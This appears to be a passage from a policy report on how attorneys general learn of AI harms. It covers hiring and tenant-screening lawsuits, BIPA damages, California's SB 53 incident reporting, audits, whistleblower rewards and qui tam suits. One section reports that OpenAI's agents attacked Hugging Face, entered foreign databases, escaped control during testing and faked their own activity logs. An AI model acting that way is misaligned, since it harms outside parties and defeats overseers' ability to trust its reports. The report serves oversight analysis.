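The best-known private suit over a hiring algorithm is Derek Mobley's against Workday. Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software and was rejected every time. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued in 2023, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability. Four more applicants over 40 joined him, each of whom had applied for hundreds of jobs and received almost no interviews, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

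Repeated rejections give an applicant much better evidence of bias than a single one. In the lending example above, one rejection raised the probability of bias only from 50 to 56 percent. Twenty in a row would raise it to about 99 percent if each were separate evidence, but they are not entirely separate, because a weakness in the applicant's record could explain all twenty. Still, someone rejected by the same vendor's software at a hundred employers can reasonably suspect bias, while the other applicants to any one of those employers usually don't have enough evidence to.

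In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin allowed the age claim against Workday to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants must choose to join. Three weeks earlier, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement (Bloomberg Law, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*). A private plaintiff could still continue a suit, and this independence from political changes is an advantage over public enforcement.

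Workday argued that the group could include hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice", according to JCA's *Hiring Discrimination Lawsuit Claiming Ageism*. Those people were still hard to find because Workday did not want to disclose which employers were its customers. In a tentative ruling, Lin proposed that applicants type in the employers' names. They would have to remember where they had applied, without knowing which employers had the AI features switched on. People had until 7 March 2026 to join, according to the plaintiffs' lawyers in Wiggins Childs' *Federal court authorizes notice in lawsuit challenging AI hiring software* (2026).

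The case was still in the trial court in mid-2026. In June Lin allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law to continue (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). In July she refused Workday an early appeal on whether job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law (Law360, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*). The two sides had exchanged some evidence by the time of the 2025 ruling (Midpage's case summary, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*). But these rulings concern who may sue and under which law, and do not include selection rates by age or an explanation of how the software scores applicants. Workday denies that its tools discriminate.

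### A tenant's score and an insurer's prediction

Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for a flat in 2021 with a housing voucher that would pay much of the rent. SafeRent, a screening company, gave her a score below the landlord's minimum, and the landlord turned her down even though she had a reference from another landlord she had paid on time for 16 years. The screening report did not explain how SafeRent had calculated the score.

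Louis and others sued in 2022, alleging that the score penalised Black and Hispanic voucher holders by relying on credit history and leaving out the voucher. Her lawyers did not need the model to argue this, because public statistics already showed that credit scores differ by race and that Black and Hispanic families hold a disproportionate share of vouchers. An attorney general's office could have made the same inference from a list of the inputs, much as an investigator could have suspected Earnest's use of college default rates.

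A federal judge let the housing discrimination claims against SafeRent proceed in 2023, and the parties settled for about $2.3 million. The court approved the settlement in November 2024. SafeRent denied wrongdoing, but for five years it may not give landlords a score for applicants with vouchers unless an independent body has validated the score. The settlement made a substantial nationwide change for a small case, but it came before a trial could have made public how the model works.

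Suits against health insurers also started from information that others had uncovered. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they rejected with the help of an automated system. Patients sued Cigna that July. In November, after the health news site STAT had investigated nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long an older patient will need care, the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth. Humana, which used the same tool, faced a similar suit in December.

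The UnitedHealth complaint alleges that nH Predict has a 90 percent error rate, because patients who appeal a denial win about nine times in ten. It also says that only about 0.2 percent of patients appeal. If 10,000 patients were denied, about 20 would appeal and 18 would win, and nobody outside the company would know how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be far lower. UnitedHealth says it does not use the tool to decide coverage, and Cigna says its system simply speeds up payment for routine tests.

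In February 2025, a Minnesota judge dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law displaced them, but let the families pursue their claims for breach of contract. In March, a California judge allowed part of the Cigna case to continue. Neither ruling determined how often the software was wrong. Discovery could answer that question, since the insurers hold the predictions and the patients' later records, but either case could settle before the answer becomes public.

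All these plaintiffs sued under older laws on discrimination, contracts or insurance, so giving attorneys general exclusive power to enforce a new AI statute would generally not have blocked their cases, or the wrongful death suit against Character.AI. A new private right to sue could allow claims over conduct that older laws don't cover, such as failing to test a model or to tell an applicant that a model was involved.

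### What keeps private plaintiffs out of court

Many companies' terms of service require customers to take disputes to arbitration, a private hearing before someone other than a judge. The same terms usually contain a class waiver, a promise not to bring or join a group claim. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a dispute over $30.22 in sales tax on a phone, the Supreme Court held that California could not refuse to enforce such a waiver in an arbitration clause. Hardly anyone will hire a lawyer over $30, so a company that takes a small amount from each of a million customers may never face a claim.

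Plaintiffs' lawyers partly get round this by filing thousands of individual arbitrations at once. The company typically owes a fee for each. In 2020 a judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate with more than 5,000 workers under its own arbitration clause, which meant over $9 million in fees. Privacy World's *2025 Year in Review Biometric Privacy Litigation* (2025) describes mass arbitration as part of plaintiffs' strategy under BIPA too. But arbitration is usually private, so it reveals little that an attorney general or another victim could use.

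Arbitration clauses and class waivers do not bind an attorney general, who never agreed to them. The Supreme Court reasoned this way about a federal agency in *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002). In 2023 a California appeals court applied the principle to the state's suits against Uber and Lyft, whose drivers had signed arbitration agreements.

Federal courts also require each plaintiff to show a concrete injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, a credit bureau wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches with names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. It sent the false alerts about 1,853 of them to other businesses. The Supreme Court held that the other 6,332 people could not recover damages over those alerts, because a false entry that nobody had seen was not a concrete harm. If a developer gave thousands of people biased scores but no employer had used them yet, most of those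 people would probably fail the same test.

State courts don't have to follow the federal rule that plaintiffs must show an injury, and if a company moves a case to federal court, the judge may send it back for lack of injury. An attorney general who sues in state court can usually seek penalties for the violation itself, without proving that anyone lost anything. In this respect, exclusive enforcement by an attorney general is stronger than a private right that plaintiffs can use only in federal court.

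The remaining barrier, which is harder to remove through legislation, is that victims of an opaque failure rarely have enough facts to reach discovery. Mobley had a hundred rejections, Louis had a score with a company's name on it, and the insurers' patients had newspaper reports. A person with one unexplained refusal has no comparable evidence. As far as the public record shows, no private suit against an AI developer began with a fault visible only inside the company.

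### Fees, footlong sandwiches and the price of a fingerprint

Goldberg and Hansen argue that private suits cost far more than they achieve. One of their examples is a suit for tens of millions of dollars against the restaurant chain Subway because some of its "foot-long" sandwiches were half an inch short. Another is a woman who filed more than 600 suits in five years over disability information on the websites of hotels where she did not intend to stay. Plaintiffs filed 2,788 cases in 2024, 67 percent more than the year before, under the federal law on unwanted calls and texts, which allows up to $1,500 per message.

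A 2023 study for the Chamber of Progress, a group that advocates for technology companies, found that class members in suits under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) received an average of $506 and their lawyers an average of $11.5 million. White Castle faced potential damages of $17 billion because the Illinois Supreme Court counted every scan of every employee's finger as a separate violation. A company facing such a sum may settle even if it thinks it would win, because losing could destroy it.

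White Castle's employees knew they were scanning their fingers, and in most of these cases nobody had misused the data. The company had failed to publish a policy and obtain signatures. Losing a fingerprint is more serious than losing a password because nobody can change a fingerprint, but $17 billion for 9,500 employees would be nearly $1.8 million each. White Castle settled for about $9.4 million, or roughly $1,000 per employee, which is closer to what the legislature intended.

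The lawyers' share of the total is more informative than comparing $506 with $11.5 million, since the first is one person's payment and the second is a whole legal team's fees. In the Facebook case, the lawyers' share was 15 percent, or $97.5 million, and an appeals court upheld it in 2022 (Bloomberg Law's *Facebook Biometric Privacy Deal Nets Attorneys $97.5 Million* (2022)). As with Texas's fees in the Google cases, how the money is split doesn't weaken deterrence.

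States also pay private lawyers large fees. Texas paid $143 million to the two firms in its Meta case, according to The Texas Tribune's *Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton is handing more of his office's work* (2025). One of them billed $97 million, according to ProPublica. The $143 million was about 10 percent of the settlement, a smaller share than in Illinois but a larger sum. Norton Rose Fulbright billed $156.5 million for the two Google cases (Bloomberg Law's *Norton Rose Fulbright Bills Texas $156 Million in Google Win* (2026)). Bloomberg Law reported that the firm's contract set partners' time at $3,780 an hour, four times their usual rate, to offset the risk of earning nothing.

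Donato had refused such terms for the Illinois lawyers, who asked for $110 million for 30,104 hours of work. His order in *In re Facebook Biometric Information Privacy Litigation* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2021) calls the resulting $3,654 an hour "not reasonable by any measure". He reduced it only to about $3,240 an hour, but he had also made the parties add $100 million to the settlement, strengthen the changes at Facebook and narrow the claims that users gave up. A class settlement needs this kind of approval from a judge, while an assurance of voluntary compliance with an attorney general often gets no comparable scrutiny.

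Goldberg and Hansen also complain that most class members don't know a company has violated anything, which they take as a sign that nobody was hurt. That is fair for a mislabelled sandwich. But when a model is biased, the harm continues because the victims don't know about it, and a lawyer who looked for it would be useful. However, lawyers look for violations that are easy to find and multiply, so they pursue cases about fingerprint clocks and website trackers rather than disparities inside private hiring models.

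### Illinois limits the damages

In August 2024 Illinois kept the right to sue but changed how courts calculate damages. A company now owes damages once for each person and method of collection, no matter how many times it scans that person, according to Mondaq's *Damages Limiting Amendment to BIPA Applies Retroactively*. For White Castle's 9,500 employees, the maximum would fall from $17 billion to $47.5 million if the violations were reckless, or $9.5 million if they were negligent. On 1 April 2026 a federal appeals court applied the limit to cases already pending when the amendment passed (Paul Hastings' *7th Circuit Confirms BIPA Amendment Has Retroactive Application*).

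New suits fell by 65 percent, from 427 in 2024 to 150 in 2025. Legal Newsline reports that settlements also fell, from more than $206 million to $136.6 million. Duane Morris thinks that lawyers moved to statutes that pay better, such as those used against website tracking. Or employers may finally have started to ask for consent, after six years of more than 300 suits a year. Only the second explanation would suggest that the suits deterred violations, and we can't tell from the number of suits which is right.

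The decline may also be temporary. Pierson, in *Illinois' Newly Tamed Biometric Privacy Law Still Has Teeth*, reports a new surge of suits after the appeals court's decision, including some against Microsoft and Walmart. Damages of $1,000 to $5,000 per person still make a large employer or technology company worth suing. A business with 20 employees would owe at most $100,000 for one method of scanning, so it is much less attractive to a lawyer than it was when damages were counted per scan.

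## What else could give attorneys general the information that private lawsuits supply?

Private lawsuits bring attorneys general leads and internal documents, but only after a victim suspects harm. A state that does not want more private suits can require companies to report the harms they find, or it can give people other than the victims a reason to look for them.

### Reports that companies have to make

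Data breach notices show how much information a reporting duty can produce. Connecticut received 1,900 of them in 2024 and just over 100 complaints about breaches, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Updated Enforcement Report Pursuant to Connecticut Data Privacy Act* (2025). Breaches suit compulsory reporting because they are definite events, and a company that must write to thousands of customers can hardly hide one from the state. But a company may not notice a breach, or may delay reporting it. To limit such delay, the Connecticut office counts the 60-day reporting period from when a company becomes aware of suspicious activity, not from when it finishes working out whose data the intruder took.

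A company can also report an event and leave out the worst part. In October 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise struck a San Francisco pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Federal rules required Cruise to report the crash, but its first reports to the federal road safety agency omitted the dragging. Cruise later paid the agency a $1.5 million penalty.

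California applied the same idea to frontier models in the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. Since January 2026, developers have had to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report need only include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it arose from the developer's internal use of the model, according to the text of the reporting section on the legal research site Counsel Stack. The attorney general can sue large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, for civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

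The attorney general may never see a report, because the Office of Emergency Services may share it with other state agencies but does not have to. The public cannot get the reports through records requests, and companies may redact what they call trade secrets even from the copies that legislators receive, according to CalMatters (2025). Starting in 2027, the office must send the legislature and the governor an annual summary that does not name companies.

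SB 53 covers four kinds of incident. Illinois has since copied the definition into the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident.
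- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The first and third depend on somebody getting hurt. California legislators chose that limit when they weakened a broader duty to report hacking before passing the bill, according to San Francisco Public Press. New York's bill at the time also covered incidents that only had the potential for serious harm, though the state later brought its act closer to California's.

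### What SB 53 told California about the 2026 incidents

The state seems to have learned nothing through the act. At a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the news site Mission Local. The act also did not cover incidents disclosed later, including agents' hijacking of a German website in May and cases in which Anthropic's and Meta's models entered outside organisations' systems. The California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI's agents also got into foreign government databases of sensitive health information. Under the third category, even that would be reportable only if it led to death or injury.

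Snow's reading can be challenged under the fourth category. The agents were taking a test of hacking ability, not one designed to find out whether they would deceive OpenAI. Sixteen days after the hearing, the research groups METR and Redwood reported that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. The state would still have to show that this demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer makes that judgement first, and a developer that wants to avoid reporting can easily decide that the risk was not materially higher.

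A broader definition would have told the state about incidents that nobody announced, though it would not have given early warning of this attack. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its agents were responsible, so a report would have been due by 4 August, two weeks after the company told the public. According to the attorney general, OpenAI has admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to describe all the incidents in detail. A report on each would have given the Office of Emergency Services at least a date and a short description, which it could have passed on to the attorney general.

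An office that receives no reports cannot tell whether companies have had no reportable incidents or have failed to report them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the same hearing that no developer's models had reached the act's thresholds when it passed, and that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

OpenAI, which lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, asked California in August 2026 to strengthen it. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wants the state to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct such as breaking into computers. This would address a weakness, since OpenAI did not recognise its agents' attack until it was over. It would also take a lot of computing power and engineering time, which large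 companies can spare more easily than their smaller competitors. In September Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*), but changing the definition in the act would require a new law.

Illinois and New York have also passed similar acts. The table draws on *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, an analysis by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) at the law firm Skadden, and on a summary of the New York act by the law firm Orrick (2026).

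| | California | New York | Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, audits from 2028 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
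| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Illinois requires every report to go directly to the attorney general, who alone can enforce the act. But the act keeps California's definition, so the Illinois attorney general probably would not have received a report on Hugging Face either.

Incident reports are also a poor way to find discrimination, because a gap between two groups' approval rates goes unnoticed until somebody calculates it. Colorado abandoned a rule that would have required companies to report discrimination when they discovered it. The rule would have produced some leads, but it would also have given companies a reason not to check. A state could avoid this problem by requiring large employers to file their selection rates every year, whatever the results, much as mortgage lenders already publish data on their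 applications.

### Risk assessments and published promises

Several privacy laws require a company to assess a risky use of data in writing and give the assessment to the attorney general on request. Connecticut's act applies this duty to face recognition, among other uses. The state's attorney general's office says in its guidance that shops using face recognition to catch thieves should count true and false matches and check whether errors affect some groups more than others. These counts could reveal discrimination that no single shopper would notice.

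The guidance on counting matches is informal, though, and the attorney general can demand an assessment only if it is relevant to an investigation. Connecticut began looking at face recognition in shops after press reports and customers' complaints about a supermarket. The company also writes the assessment, knowing the state may read it. Although an honest company will record any problems it finds, a careless one may write a reassuring document without testing anything.

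SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* web page. These summaries are one of the few routine sources of information about models that nobody outside the company can use. But they go to the same emergency office as the incident reports, and SB 53 sets no particular standards for developers' published safety frameworks and reports, according to a California Assembly summary of the bill. The developers' summaries may be most useful after something goes wrong, when the attorney general can demand the full assessment and compare the two.

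The published frameworks can also give attorneys general leads, because anyone can compare the promises in them with a company's later statements. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI said it believed it had complied, and the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. The group didn't need inside information to make the allegation, but determining whether OpenAI violated the law would probably require it.

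### Independent audits

From 2028, a large frontier developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes, though the developer can make auditors read them on its premises and restrict note-taking. The report must describe any material departure from the act's requirements and assess the developer's internal compliance controls in detail. An audit is a much better way than a complaint portal to detect that a developer skipped a safety test its framework had promised.

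However, the attorney general receives a redacted copy, and any access to the report on request is also "with redactions". The developer must keep the full version for as long as the model is in use plus five years, so an attorney general who becomes suspicious will at least know which document to demand. The audit covers compliance with "this Section", which deals with frameworks, transparency reports and risk summaries, although Levi and colleagues describe it as covering compliance with the act. The duty to report incidents is in the next section, so an auditor would examine the company's procedure for identifying incidents but might not check whether the company had reported each one.

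Voluntary audits can leave out the information a state most wants. Mission Local reports that METR and Redwood agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. A court would ask similar questions in deciding whether OpenAI had been careless. Under the Illinois act, a developer can't remove a subject that the audit must cover.

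California has begun regulating AI auditors before requiring leading developers to be audited. In 2024 Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required yearly audits of these developers, and SB 53 left the audits out. On 9 September 2026 he signed two laws that create a system for recognising independent verification organisations and a state register of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the register must open by January 2029, and that from then on only registered auditors may audit compliance with state law. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, objected that California was setting up its own regime while national and international standards were still developing. Its concern about conflicting rules is reasonable, but New York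 City's hiring law shows the risk of requiring audits without standards, because an audit based on random numbers can formally comply with it.

Audits could also reveal discrimination to attorneys general if the auditor has complete data and the state sees unfavourable results. A law could require the auditor to send the selection rates directly to the attorney general before the client decides whether to publish them. The Meta settlement already allows its auditor to take concerns to the states without going through the company.

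### A specialised inspector

An agency with the power to inspect can choose companies because they do something risky, as bank examiners do, so it may find harm that nobody has complained about. California's privacy agency, CalPrivacy, can audit businesses that present a significant risk to people's privacy, with or without advance notice. Under rules in force since January 2026, companies that use automated systems for decisions about jobs, loans or housing must also assess the risks, and either CalPrivacy or the attorney general can require them to hand over the assessment within 30 days.

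CalPrivacy could use this power to examine the biased hiring model that neither applicants nor private lawyers can see, because California's privacy act gives job applicants rights. But CalPrivacy enforces privacy law, not employment law, so it would have to pass evidence of discrimination to another agency. Its auditing function is also too new for anyone to judge what it can find. In early 2025 it had about a dozen enforcement staff, who could have inspected at most a small fraction of the state's employers.

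Inspectors who work inside a company can still miss what is happening there. Federal bank examiners had offices at Wells Fargo while its employees opened perhaps two million accounts without customers' permission. The examiners' agency admitted in a 2017 review that they had known in January 2010 of 700 whistleblower complaints about the bank's sales practices, and it found no record that they had followed up. The *Los Angeles Times* exposed the pressure on sales staff in 2013. More legal powers would not have changed the examiners' response, because they already had access and information and did not act on it.

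### Employees who already know

Employees can reveal a skipped test or a hidden incident without waiting for an inspector. SB 53 protects certain employees from retaliation if they tell the attorney general about a violation of the act, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal reporting channel, according to the National Law Review. But late amendments limited the protection to people in critical safety roles, San Francisco Public Press reports, leaving out thousands of other employees, freelancers, outside partners and board members. An older California law protects employees in any role, but only if they report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law. An engineer outside the safety team may therefore have no protection if she reports a danger that breaks no law.

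Protection from dismissal does little to help someone who expects no one else in the industry to hire her, so some laws also offer money. The federal securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of what it collects when its penalties exceed $1 million. The best evidence that rewards encourage employees to report fraud comes from the study of corporate frauds by Dyck, Morse and Zingales. Employees revealed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, where federal law often entitles them to a share of the recovery, but only 14 percent in other industries. Health care differs in other ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

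A small change in each employee's willingness to speak can have a large effect on *p*, the chance that a company is penalised. Suppose ten people know that a developer skipped a promised test, and each has a 5 percent chance of telling the state. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one tells the state is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. If each has a 15 percent chance, it rises to about 80 percent. Colleagues who share fears will not decide independently, so the gain would be smaller.

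But a reward based on penalties is a weak incentive when the penalties are small. Thirty percent of SB 53's $1 million maximum penalty is $300,000, and an engineer at a leading laboratory may earn more than that in a year and own shares worth several times as much. Rewards also attract bad tips. The securities regulator received nearly 25,000 tips in its 2024 fiscal year, and two people sent more than half of them. A state office with three people would need help sorting even a fraction of that many.

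None of this will reveal a bias the company has never measured. But an employee can report that the company refused to test its model, and in Massachusetts that refusal could itself support a case.

### Suing on the state's behalf

The federal False Claims Act goes further by letting a private person sue a company that has defrauded the government, in what lawyers call a *qui tam* suit. The person files the suit under seal, so that the defendant does not see it, and gives the government the evidence. The government then has 60 days, which courts often extend, to decide whether to take over. The person normally receives 15 to 25 percent of the recovery if the government takes over and 25 to 30 percent if she continues alone. People filed 979 of these suits in the 2024 fiscal year. Many states have similar laws.

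This arrangement works unusually well for failures that are hard to see from outside, because the person suing does not have to be a victim. The Supreme Court held in *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. Stevens* (2000) that she can rely on the government's injury, which avoids the main obstacle in *TransUnion*. An engineer who knows that her employer invented its test results can therefore sue even if nobody outside the company has noticed any harm. The act also generally bars suits based on facts already in the news, unless the person suing was an original source of the information, which addresses much of Goldberg and Hansen's complaint about lawyers who copy a regulator's case.

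The existing laws apply only when a company cheats the government. They could cover a vendor that sold a state agency a screening tool with a false claim about bias testing, but not one that sold the same tool to a private employer. A legislature could take the same approach to violations of an AI act. California did something similar for labour law in 2004 by letting workers sue for penalties on the state's behalf. Most of the money goes to the state. Workers must first notify the state, and an arbitration clause cannot take away their right to bring these suits altogether.

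California's experience also shows the risk of too many suits. Lawyers filed thousands of notices a year, and businesses complained of expensive suits over trivial errors on pay slips. In 2024 the legislature reduced the penalties for employers that had taken reasonable steps to comply, required plaintiffs to have suffered the violations themselves, and raised workers' share of the penalties from 25 to 35 percent. Requiring plaintiffs to have suffered the violations themselves would be a mistake in an AI law, because it would shut out insiders, who are usually the only people with evidence.

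### Narrower private suits

Legislatures can also give victims a limited right to sue. The simplest limit allows a court to order a change but not to award damages. This would give plaintiffs discovery at a much lower risk to the company than damages of $1,000 per person. Title III of the Americans with Disabilities Act sets this limit for suits against shops, hotels and other businesses, but lets winning plaintiffs recover lawyers' fees. Plaintiffs still filed more than 8,000 federal suits under it in 2024, some of them because state laws add damages. The woman in Goldberg and Hansen's example used it to sue more than 600 times over hotel websites. A similar right for AI harms may therefore attract mass litigation if it covers lawyers' fees, but without fees hardly anyone would pay for the experts needed to challenge a model.

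Another limit requires plaintiffs to notify the attorney general before suing. California's original privacy act had such a rule for data breach suits, but Attorney General Becerra complained in 2018 that processing the notices would waste his staff's time, and the legislature removed it. Notices are more useful when they contain evidence. Under Proposition 65, California's 1986 law on toxic chemicals, a private enforcer who alleges a missing warning must consult an expert who has reviewed the exposure data, then give 60 days' notice before suing. The attorney general receives the supporting facts and can take over the case.

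Proposition 65 is probably the closest existing model for finding harm that victims cannot see. People cannot taste a trace of lead in a spice, so private groups buy products and have laboratories test them. The groups do not have to show that anyone fell ill, and they keep a quarter of any penalty. A similar AI law could pay testers to send paired applications to lenders or to question chatbots thousands of times. It would not help with systems that outsiders cannot access. It might also repeat two of Proposition 65's failings. Lawyers' fees take most of the money in private settlements, and many businesses post warnings about negligible risks just to avoid a suit.

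A third approach reserves private suits for serious harm. For example, a 2024 draft of a federal privacy law defined "substantial privacy harm" to include financial losses of at least $10,000 and injuries that need medical treatment. Businesses prefer this limit because it removes suits over technicalities. The suits it allows would give attorneys general little new information. Families who have lost a child know that something went wrong and can already sue under ordinary injury law, while an applicant who can't tell whether a model harmed her couldn't show that the harm was serious.

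### What Congress might add

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three major bills on frontier AI, but none had become law. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

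The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would improve detection the most because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They could see a skipped test or an escaped agent without waiting for the developer to classify it as an incident. The example of the Wells Fargo examiners suggests that this works only if the evaluators follow up on what they learn. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which would give a company in Hugging Face's position a clearer claim. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

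None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, but the federal evaluators would help an attorney general only if the regulator shared their findings. Federal rules could also reduce the information a state receives. SB 53 allows California's Office of Emergency Services to accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule instead of the state's own, even if the federal rule doesn't require developers to send California anything.
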